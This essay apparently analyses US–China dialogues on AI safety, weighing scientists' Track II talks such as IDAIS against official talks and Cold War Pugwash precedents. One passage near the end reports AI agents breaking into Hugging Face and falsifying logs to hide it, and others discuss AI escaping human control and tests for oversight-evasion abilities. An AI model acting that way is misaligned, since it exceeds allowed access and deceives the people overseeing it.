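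A few days after the conference opened, China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that experts "from home and abroad reached a consensus" to coordinate on AI governance. This wording makes it sound as if everyone at an event with more than 100 separate forums agreed.

Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described the IDAIS statement as "formulated during the WAIC", the World AI Conference, but the scientists' meeting ended the day before the conference opened. The mistake made the work of a foreign charity and its local partners look like a product of the government's own event. In the same article, Yao, a founder of IDAIS, promoted Shanghai as one of the best places in the world for work on AI safety governance. He may believe it, but the city was also using that claim to promote Li's new organization.

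Two other articles give hawks much less to complain about, since neither used Hinton to promote the Action Plan. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), also published by Yicai, got the order of events right and mentioned the statement only at the end. Most of the article covered Hinton's warnings, including his comparison of AI to a tiger cub that its owner must train not to kill him when it grows up. Hinton said that no country wants AI to take over, so any country that found a way to prevent it would gladly share it. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks*, from the tech outlet TMTPost, covered the speech in much the same way and mentioned his meeting with Chen only in the last line.

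These are only a few articles, all in English and therefore written mostly for foreigners. Chinese-language coverage could be quite different. There is also no known case of a Chinese diplomat citing the Shanghai signatories in support of the plan, the step in the hawks' argument that would matter most to other governments.

The organizers could have avoided some of the confusion with the Action Plan by releasing the statement a month later from London, though it would then have received less attention in China. They released it in the same city as the conference, on the evening before it opened, probably because many of the scientists were staying to speak there.

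### Do the texts go beyond Chinese policy?

Defenders of the dialogues can reply that the scientists ask for things Beijing hasn't accepted. This is true of the Shanghai demand for third-party assessments, and even more so of the Venice proposal, as Gardels printed it, to tie market access to global standards.

Beijing could more easily accept the Venice demand that developers prove to domestic authorities that their systems are safe, because it would fit fairly well with the safety assessments Chinese regulators already require.

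The reply largely refutes the claim that the scientists just repeat Beijing's positions, but it is weaker against the claim that Beijing benefits from associating with them. State media can quote the part about cooperation and ignore the part about audits, which is easy because the texts don't criticize any country by name. A Chinese official can applaud a sentence like "All developers should allow outside assessments." He would have much less use for "China does not allow outside assessments," but the Chinese participants would be very unlikely to sign that.

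### Do they help safety-minded people in China?

Defenders also argue that the statements help people inside the Chinese system who take extreme risks seriously. A researcher who wants his ministry to fund tests for deceptive AI has a better chance if he can show that Yao and Hinton both think the work is urgent.

Chinese leaders have begun to talk more about these risks. At the July 2026 conference, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI quotes the speech as a promising sign, and a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* called it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. At the same conference a year earlier, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned that self-improving AI could escape human control. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly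 on the subject before.

It is less clear that the leaders mean the same thing by "human control" as the scientists do. The DigiChina contributor doubted it, citing an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech. The essay seemed to widen the term to include preserving human judgment and power. A party that insists on directing society could find this idea attractive for reasons unrelated to the risk of deceptive AI models.

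Nor has anyone shown that IDAIS caused the change. The 2025 conference had its first plenary session on AI safety, but Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in the rest of the programme, compared with 15 the year before. Concordia also has a stake in the answer, since its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. The reply is plausible, because Chinese officials do listen to famous scientists, but the evidence does not yet establish it.

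### Would staying away help?

The last reply is that a boycott would let Beijing dominate the discussion. This is persuasive for big public events. The presidents and prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended the 2026 conference, according to WAIC, presumably for reasons other than hearing Western computer scientists. Without those scientists, visiting leaders would still hear China's offer of technology and cooperation, but probably less about losing control of AI. Hinton used his 2025 keynote to ask how humans could avoid being overtaken by the systems they build, which was a more uncomfortable message than Li's.

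This argument is much less persuasive for closed dialogues. They have no public audience, so withdrawing from them would not give up a public platform. The case for holding them depends on what the participants learn or what the governments later do.

Western scientists can also take part without accepting everything their hosts propose. Hinton could have given his speech without meeting the Party secretary, or he could have published his own account of what he said at the meeting. The second would have been better, since a private meeting with a Politburo member is a rare chance to explain the danger to someone with power, and the official account leaves out which risks Hinton raised.

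## What does the Cold War record of scientists' talks show?

Supporters of AI talks with China often cite the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Gardels likens IDAIS to Pugwash and says the conferences helped achieve treaties on nuclear tests, missile defence, the spread of nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological arms. Critics can cite the same conferences, because Moscow chose and supervised its delegates and hoped to use them for propaganda. Archival records confirm the supervision. They also make it likely that American scientists changed some Soviet minds about missile defence, though nobody has proved that this was decisive for the treaty on it.

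Pugwash grew out of a 1955 manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists, who urged their colleagues to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of Cyrus Eaton, a businessman who paid for the meeting. Regular conferences followed. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a small committee picked the guests, often on personal recommendation, and applied the Chatham House Rule. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had led it for many years.

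### The test ban of 1963

Official talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958 and soon stalled, largely over verification. The United States wanted inspectors to check whether a suspicious tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but the Soviet Union suspected they would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed a "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record tremors without an inspector present. British Pugwash (2025) says this meeting influenced the test ban treaty signed the next year.

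The idea was clever, but the treaty didn't use it. The governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but kept testing underground. They would have needed the boxes for a ban on underground tests.

Sachse makes a better case for Pugwash, based on personal contacts. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to its Moscow conference in late 1960, shortly before they became advisers to President Kennedy. Wiesner got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at official talks in Geneva. Sachse argues that such contacts kept efforts to end nuclear testing going through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. But other people carried messages too, including Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who went between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Coming close to nuclear war over Cuba probably did more to change both leaders' minds than any conference did.

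### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

The best-documented case of influence involves anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. The argument against them isn't obvious, because they sound purely defensive.

If the Soviet Union could shoot down 200 of America's 1,000 missiles, the United States could restore the threat by building a few hundred more, probably for less than the interceptors had cost. The Soviets would then want more interceptors. Interceptors could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a defence that couldn't stop 1,000 missiles might stop the 100 that survived a surprise attack. Each country would therefore have a reason to strike first and to fear that the other would.

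American scientists had worked this out before they took it to Pugwash. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* traces what happened next, relying heavily on Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist who worked in the Moscow archives. In January 1964, at a conference in Udaipur, India, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, argued for missile defence. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic to their view. The evidence for his change of mind comes mainly from two Americans who met him before and after it.

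Millionshchikov was well placed to pass the argument on because he was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and, with the American scientist Paul Doty, chaired a smaller Soviet–American group that met after Pugwash conferences. In *Arms control physics*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel credits him and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement drew political leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the smaller group.

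In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with missile defenses, later reduced to one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The last step, from the scientists to the Soviet leaders, is the hardest to establish. The scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, but Rani found very little evidence that they raised the subject directly with either man. The leaders could also hear the argument from other people. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made it to Kosygin in person in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. A month later Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who was not part of Pugwash, wrote to the leadership in favour of limits.

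Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and they may have decided that their interceptors would never work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani thinks it is about as likely that they would have agreed anyway as that the scientists' advice was crucial. That seems fair, and it is a much weaker claim than Gardels's. She doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race directly, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing, but she thinks it improved relations and made later agreements easier.

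American politics mattered too. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), von Hippel recalls that the US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and Congress began listening to scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat. President Nixon was then "forced to cash in" the system as a bargaining chip. A hawk could reply that Nixon could bargain with the system only because the United States was building it.

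### A Soviet list of successes

Millionshchikov claimed more for Pugwash. In a September 1972 report to the Academy, he listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quotes the report in a set of slides. It is an unusual look at how a Soviet participant described the talks to his own side, but Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he wrote it to justify continued government support.

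Moscow also broke two of the agreements on his list. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a vice-president of Millionshchikov's Academy, had pressed for it. Moscow broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found the radar in 1983, but Western governments learned the scale of the germ weapons programme only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. A hawk could reasonably conclude that verification matters more than the goodwill of the scientists who propose an agreement.

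### What Moscow wanted from Pugwash

Using the Soviet Pugwash committee's records, the historian Fabian Lüscher shows how closely the Communist Party supervised the Soviet delegation. The Party's top leadership approved the four men who went to Nova Scotia in 1957. Three were scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but was there for the KGB. The next year, the delegates received 12 pages of directives to "mobilize scientists" against nuclear weapons and to bring up Sputnik, whose launch had just shown how far Soviet rockets could reach.

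The Party also used Pugwash in its propaganda. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko pointed out that the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests could strengthen Soviet demands for disarmament, and in August 1957 the leadership ordered a press campaign. Within two weeks, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement backing Moscow's latest proposal, which was to halt tests without inspections. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where a Nobel laureate said he was happy that the government shared their view. Chinese media's use of the IDAIS scientists is part of today's complaint about legitimacy, but the Soviet campaign was far more organized than any known use of those scientists.

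Moscow also backed front organizations, groups that looked independent but served Soviet policy. The French physicist and communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie was president of the best known, the World Peace Council, and had helped Russell organize the first Pugwash meeting. Western governments therefore had some reason to be suspicious of Pugwash. British officials at first dismissed its conferences as "communist front gatherings", and in 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff study of the conferences. Soviet hawks, by contrast, complained that Pugwash served Western imperialism.

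Historians' work doesn't support the charge that Pugwash was itself a front. Russell was strongly anti-communist, and Kraft and Sachse describe Western organizers who watched for Soviet manipulation and tried to invite Westerners from both left and right. Such precautions could make the organizers less useful to Moscow, even though they couldn't stop it from praising their work.

Eaton made this harder. He was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. According to Sachse, he told reporters that September that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because Washington wouldn't admit physicists from China. The three American members of the organizing committee publicly distanced themselves from him. The committee also barred anyone from publicizing the Moscow conference without consulting it. The Soviet members accepted this because they wanted to reach decision-makers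 in Washington, who would not listen to scientists known as Moscow's guests.

Western governments then began to see the conferences as useful and tried to influence them in turn. Britain asked the physicist John Cockcroft to assemble a politically reliable team for Moscow, and the Foreign Office later tried to shape who went and what they said. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from holding separate Pugwash meetings with Soviet scientists. British and American scientists risked much less by ignoring such pressure than Soviet scientists did.

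Soviet supervision also helped the Americans, because Moscow sent people it trusted, and those people could reach Soviet leaders more easily than most Western scientists could reach their own. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". The Party's control loosened with time, and by the mid-1960s Soviet delegates could argue with each other in front of foreigners. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* concludes that the West influenced the East more than the reverse, which fits the evidence on missile defence, at least.

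But Moscow also decided who could not attend. Sakharov, by then a dissident, wrote to the Pugwash Conferences in 1975 and 1982, and the second letter never reached the intended meeting. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference abstract, says the letters criticized Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of Pugwash. The delegates Moscow approved could hardly have said the same.

Historians may never settle how much influence the Pugwash conferences had, because Pugwash's leaders preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and many nuclear records are still secret.

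### Seismic monitors in Kazakhstan

Scientists working unofficially achieved something more useful than a statement in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic monitors near both countries' nuclear test sites. The main organizers were Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American group, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. By July American seismologists were recording tremors in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site.

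This was close to the black-box idea of 1962, except that foreigners ran the equipment. It showed that Moscow could accept monitoring on its soil, which many American officials had doubted. The recordings also helped with a technical dispute. Rock under the Kazakh test site carries seismic waves more efficiently than rock under Nevada, so from far away a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. An analyst who didn't correct for this could wrongly accuse Moscow of exceeding the agreed limit on underground tests.

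The agreement suited Gorbachev, who had suspended Soviet tests in 1985 and wanted Washington to do the same. The Reagan administration never did, and American tests continued until 1992. The agreement also had a large gap, because the Americans had to switch off their instruments during explosions once Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Still, a seismologist could use the data without trusting Velikhov or Gorbachev, whereas a reader of a consensus statement has to wonder what the signatories were free to say.

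### Which conditions hold for AI talks with China?

Rani attributes Pugwash's success on missile defence to its participants' access to leaders, frequent contact that built trust, and the leaders' existing interest in a deal. She chose the case because it looked like a big success, so it can't show how often such talks fail. The seismic agreement suggests that talks also benefit from addressing a technical question that can be answered.

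The Chinese participants have good access to their government. Guest and colleagues compare their government ties to those of the Soviet delegates, and a participant such as Xue Lan, who has advised China's cabinet, can probably get a message to senior officials. The American participants have less access than their counterparts did in the 1960s. Wiesner went from a Pugwash conference to the White House, but no IDAIS scientist is known to have a comparable position under Trump. The Brookings team has more government experience, though its leader served under Biden.

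Frequent contact is easier to find in the current AI dialogues. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams keep bringing back many of the same people, much as Doty and Millionshchikov's group did. IDAIS meets less often, and its participants change more.

The technical questions about AI are harder than those of the Cold War. Physicists could estimate how many extra missiles would overwhelm a defence, and seismologists could check whether an instrument had picked up an explosion, but nobody can yet calculate how likely an advanced AI system is to escape human control.

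Narrower questions look more promising. Scientists from both countries could test whether someone can restore dangerous biological knowledge removed from an open-weight model, or whether someone can fake an AI chip's record of its use. A reliable record would be the closest AI equivalent to the seismometers in Kazakhstan. But those seismometers revealed little except tremors, while inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company builds its models.

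Whether both governments want an agreement also matters a great deal. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one in 1972, and they signed a treaty. In 1986 only Gorbachev wanted to stop nuclear testing, and good monitoring didn't persuade Reagan. Washington and Beijing now both want a way to report serious AI incidents, so unofficial experts could usefully work out how each side would check the other's reports. Neither government has offered to accept the audits and red lines that the IDAIS scientists want, and the Cold War record gives little reason to think scientists could persuade them to.

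## Why do some hawks back official talks but distrust those led by scientists?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the clearest example of a hawk who treats the two kinds of talks differently. In April 2026 he attacked Senator Sanders for hosting two Chinese scholars on an AI panel. About two weeks later he announced that Washington and Beijing would start official talks on AI, and he now leads the American side. The argument for preferring official talks is that officials have authority, bargaining power and control over what they reveal, and that voters can hold them responsible. No prominent hawk seems to have made this whole argument against the scientists' dialogues, but several have made parts of it about other contacts with China.

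### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The official talks started poorly in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese side soon turned to export controls, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman said they had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the spokesman talked about AI serving "the progress of human civilization".

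The first meeting didn't happen for another four months, and relations over AI got worse in the meantime. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how the system would work.

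China's Commerce Ministry counted the AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times. The two men who negotiate tariffs therefore also run the official talks on AI.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing confirmed both. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

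The announcement also left out most of the details the channel would need to work. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share.

Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent then described their unwritten understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major. In the Chinese account,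 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Neither government is known to have reported on it by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time that year.

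Official contact had produced little that anyone could check. Its results were the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, an unwritten understanding about other military decisions, and an incident channel with no published rules.

### Authority, leverage and accountability

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official and a well-known hawk, supports talks between leaders. On 1 December 2026 he said that the administration insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific but is willing to "potentially bargain and make a deal of some kind", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was talking about relations in general, not AI, but his remark illustrates an advantage of official talks, which is that officials can bargain on their government's behalf. If a Chinese general offered to warn Washington before exercises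 with drone swarms, Colby could find out what the American military would do in return and reply, while a scientist such as Yoshua Bengio could only give his opinion of the offer.

But authority doesn't guarantee results. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In late 2026, disagreements within the American administration were slowing the two militaries' work on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

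Officials can also offer concessions or threaten penalties. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, recommends combining narrow talks with maximum pressure on export controls. Only a government can apply that pressure, as Washington did in November. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and a rule restricting China's access to such chips took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Beijing objected, but the meeting went ahead, so Washington evidently didn't have to relax its chip controls to get it.

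Private experts have no such leverage, and hawks can point to a case where some experts argued for giving it up. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' 2023 dialogue on the digital economy, the American delegates joined the Chinese in recommending against export restrictions on AI chips. By contrast, the known texts of the AI scientists' statements contain no request for relief from chip controls.

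The argument about leverage also works against official talks. Bessent could help to ease chip controls, which a scientist can only recommend, and he meets He Lifeng in talks where both men want a trade deal. Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks something like this has already happened, with Beijing gaining "the easing of the technology embargo" and Washington gaining nothing strategically, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent disagrees, saying that Trump has taken a "very firm line" and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best AI chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence. Either way, people who fear that talks will weaken chip controls have more reason to worry about Bessent's talks than about the Safe AI Forum's.

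Bessent's complaint about the Sanders panel, that foreigners were telling Americans how to regulate AI, was about accountability. It implies that Americans should decide this through people they have elected. Voters can punish a president's party if they dislike what he agrees to with Xi, but they didn't elect the scientists who sign the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) statements and can't remove them.

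This is a good reason for keeping decisions with officials, but a weak one for stopping scientists from making proposals. It also depends on voters knowing what the officials agreed to. IDAIS publishes statements that anyone can criticize, but Americans know about the military understanding from Shenzhen mainly because Bessent described it on television.

Bessent doesn't seem to oppose all unofficial contact either. He gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, whose dialogue had produced the recommendation on chips. He may object to Chinese government advisers speaking at the Capitol, or to Sanders, rather than to experts meeting in private.

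Another worry is that people who are too eager for talks will give things up to get them. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions complaints by American policymakers that Washington has to make concessions just to get Beijing to the table. It cites Republicans on the House select committee, who issued a list of demands to Xi before he met Biden, and Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. A hawk could extend this complaint to the scientists, arguing that if famous Americans keep warning that humanity may not survive without cooperation, Beijing may conclude that Washington is desperate and ask for more.

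However, the original complaint was about official dialogues, so it gives no reason to prefer them. Beijing can also distinguish Bengio's views from those of Trump, who said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". And Chinese scientists sign the same warnings, which makes China look just as worried.

### "Talk, but don't sign anything"

Some critics of agreements with Beijing distinguish between holding talks and signing agreements, regardless of who holds the talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes official talks but opposes any binding limit on AI. It argues that limits hurt whichever country obeys them, and that nobody could tell whether China was obeying.

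The institute cites the 1922 treaty in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built whatever warships it wanted, while the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The institute also cites the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme, which was worse because Moscow never left the Biological Weapons Convention. In the institute's view, AI would allow both kinds of cheating. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but a model's parameter count (the number of values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what it can do.

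The examples are weaker than they look, because it isn't clear that either treaty stopped the United States from building weapons it would otherwise have built. For much of the 1920s and early 1930s, Congress didn't pay for all the warships that the naval treaties allowed, so the treaties were not the main limit on the US Navy. President Nixon ended America's offensive germ weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed. The point about verification is stronger, because a promise not to train a certain kind of model would be very hard to check today, and the Soviet case shows how long a violation can stay hidden.

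The R Street Institute does want a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline, voluntary norms, and progress towards a consensus on military AI. The incident channel fits this advice. Unofficial talks fit it too, because private experts can't sign anything that binds the United States. Officials who need something to announce after a summit are more likely to agree to the "deliverables" that the institute fears. The institute would still dislike much of what the IDAIS scientists ask governments to do, such as making access to markets depend on an audit.

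Others doubt the value of official talks themselves. Kimmel describes "one vocal camp", without naming anyone in it, that thinks Beijing benefits from drawn-out negotiations because they delay any change. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a China institute at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, similarly said the 2026 summits had served Xi's goal, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Kuo was judging the summits as a whole, and his remark doesn't suggest that he would refuse an AI hotline. Some American hawks probably reject both official and unofficial talks on AI, but they are surprisingly hard to name.

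Talks with China cause harmful delay if they stop Washington from doing something else. In November they didn't, since the new chip rules came out the same week as the summit.

Kimmel's camp also complains that China was slow to enforce earlier promises on trade and hacking, that its companies copy American models and release their own for anyone to download, and that some of those Chinese models reflect authoritarian values. Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI is also ambiguous, like the word *anquan*. He may want to protect users or to free China from foreign technology.

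Kimmel accepts most of this but thinks it is a reason to choose topics carefully. He would limit the AI talks to dangers that threaten both countries and leave export controls to the economic talks. He expects no agreement on censorship, so he wants Washington to prepare countermeasures at home and help American AI spread abroad.

### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel's September 2026 poll comes closest to measuring this disagreement. It compared former American negotiators with people in current Track II talks. Each group scored 12 topics from 1 to 5 for importance and for the chance of meaningful progress. Both groups considered the topics important, though the Track II group considered them more urgent. The negotiators gave only nuclear risk and repairs to open-source software a better than even chance of meaningful progress.

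Kimmel's summary doesn't include the size of either group, which matters a lot. A score he describes as above 50% presumably means an average above 3, the middle of the scale. If ten negotiators gave a topic an average of 3.1 and one of them changed a 4 to a 2, the average would fall to 2.9 and the topic would drop off the list. The poll is therefore poor evidence that exactly two topics are promising, but it is decent evidence that the Track II group is more hopeful, because the gap appeared on nearly every topic.

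Nuclear risk may also have scored well because Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement in that area. Kimmel adds that the software topic might benefit from a statement of principles but requires close cooperation. That cooperation would be hard to arrange because Washington is accusing Chinese companies of copying American models and Chinese hackers of breaking into American networks.

This poll offers little support for hawks who prefer official talks, because the respondents with the most experience of such talks were the ones pessimistic about what they could achieve. Those respondents were former negotiators, not necessarily hawks, and Kimmel didn't ask them whether Track II was worthwhile. They could expect little from diplomats and still want scientists to keep meeting, or they could think both kinds of talks were useless.

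Kimmel sees a wider gap between negotiators and people who work on AI safety. He criticizes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China declare how much computing power they have and pause AI training by 2029. Such plans rely on comparisons with arms control. Kimmel thinks China's nuclear forces today are a closer comparison, since Beijing appears to be building towards parity instead of accepting limits while it is behind. If he is right, Beijing would probably see a pause as an attempt to keep it in second place, whether an American official or a scientist proposed it.

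### The fear of leaked know-how

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share America's lead with China. Officials are easier to hold to that, because they know what is classified and can lose their jobs for revealing it. A scientist visiting Shanghai has no government colleague with him to warn him if he is about to reveal too much.

Guest and Williams think the talks could do a lot of good, but they take this worry seriously and separate it into two dangers. Participants could teach the other side how to build AI that is useful for attacks, or for both civilian and military purposes. They could also reveal how capable their own country's AI is when their government would rather keep that secret.

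Safety research can cause the first problem. In one common technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer, which makes the model easier to control but also more useful. An American who explained an improved version of this technique to Chinese colleagues might help them build a safer chatbot, but also a better assistant for hackers. Even research on what happens inside a model seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

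The second danger is that talks could reveal what a country's AI can do or where it is vulnerable, even if no one explains a method. Someone might reveal a secret hoping to build trust, or a discussion of where companies are investing might show what they can do. If Chinese officials learned that the AI running an American power grid was easy to fool, they would know where to attack. If they learned that American cyber defences were excellent, they could invest in other weapons. They might also act more boldly once they knew what the United States had.

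Guest and Williams don't conclude that people should stop meeting. They list subjects that carry little risk, including:

- how companies carry out audits and tests before releasing a model
- what each country has learned from regulating AI
- which red lines both countries could accept
- how an accident or misuse could lead to catastrophe
- how to notice when an AI system is behaving strangely
- how to test for abilities that would help an AI system escape human oversight

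Discussing red lines is fairly safe because neither side has to explain how its own models work to agree that no model should help make nerve gas. Discussing technical methods takes more care, so Guest and Williams prefer methods that do little to make a model more capable.

The list covers only what is on the agenda. Guest and Williams explicitly leave out the chance that attending makes people easier targets for spies, for example through a laptop in a hotel room. An agenda also can't control what people discuss over dinner, and members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue credit their early dinners with helping them speak frankly.

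For IDAIS the risk looks modest. Its statements mostly cover red lines, audits and testing, which are on the safer list, and most of its Western participants are academics and policy experts who are unlikely to know a company's latest secrets. The closed Geneva meetings of 2023, which Western AI companies joined, posed a more obvious risk of a leak. If the American agencies are right about distillation, Chinese companies can learn far more by querying American models on a large scale than from anything academics say at IDAIS meetings.

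Former American officials who favour safety talks have pointed out that information also flows from China to the United States. McGuire expects little from negotiations, but he told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. A country with a small lead can reasonably guard how it builds its models, but it loses much less by exchanging information about how they fail. It might also learn of a danger in a Chinese laboratory before that danger reaches an American network.

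This reply works only if the information reaches someone who can use it, and some Track II participants say the Trump administration listens less than its predecessors did.

Official talks wouldn't remove the risk either, since Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could reveal some of the same information. But his government would have chosen to reveal it, and Guest and Williams count a disclosure as unintended only if it goes against the government's wishes. Hawks care about that choice. Still, a Treasury official who doesn't know how a test works may not realize what he is revealing.

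### Why officials still need technical people

The R Street Institute criticizes both Beijing's and Washington's choice of negotiators. It says Beijing sent Foreign Ministry officials without technical expertise to the Biden-era talks, which "greatly limited the substance" of the discussion. It also criticizes Trump for putting Bessent in charge, arguing that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". If R Street is right, excluding scientists weakens official talks too.

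The incident channel shows why some hawks prefer official talks to those led by scientists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

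These two thresholds can lead to different decisions about the same incident. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing, while Chan's might not have, since no hospital closed. A low threshold would have given China early warning of agents that could attack its companies, but it would also have revealed a good deal about what OpenAI's models could do. Choosing sensibly between the two thresholds requires someone who understands both the models and the politics.

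Melanie Sisson, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The distinction is sensible, but a government warned of an incident may be unable to tell which kind it is. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American bank, Beijing would say it was an accident whether or not it was. The participants in the Thailand talks ran into the same problem when they acted out an accidental attack.

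Hawks could accept all this and still not want IDAIS. Governments can hire engineers or borrow them from companies, and put them in the official delegation under the same rules as everyone else. Kimmel's idea of inviting public comments before the talks would also leave officials in charge. An arrangement like this would probably be best for Washington, but it was still some way off as of September 2026. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned channel did not include private companies.

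However, Washington can't choose whom Beijing sends. If the Chinese delegation again consists of diplomats and trade officials, American engineers will have nobody to discuss model testing with. The computer scientists and governance experts who could answer their questions, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, already attend the unofficial talks.

### Did unofficial talks shape the 2026 agenda?

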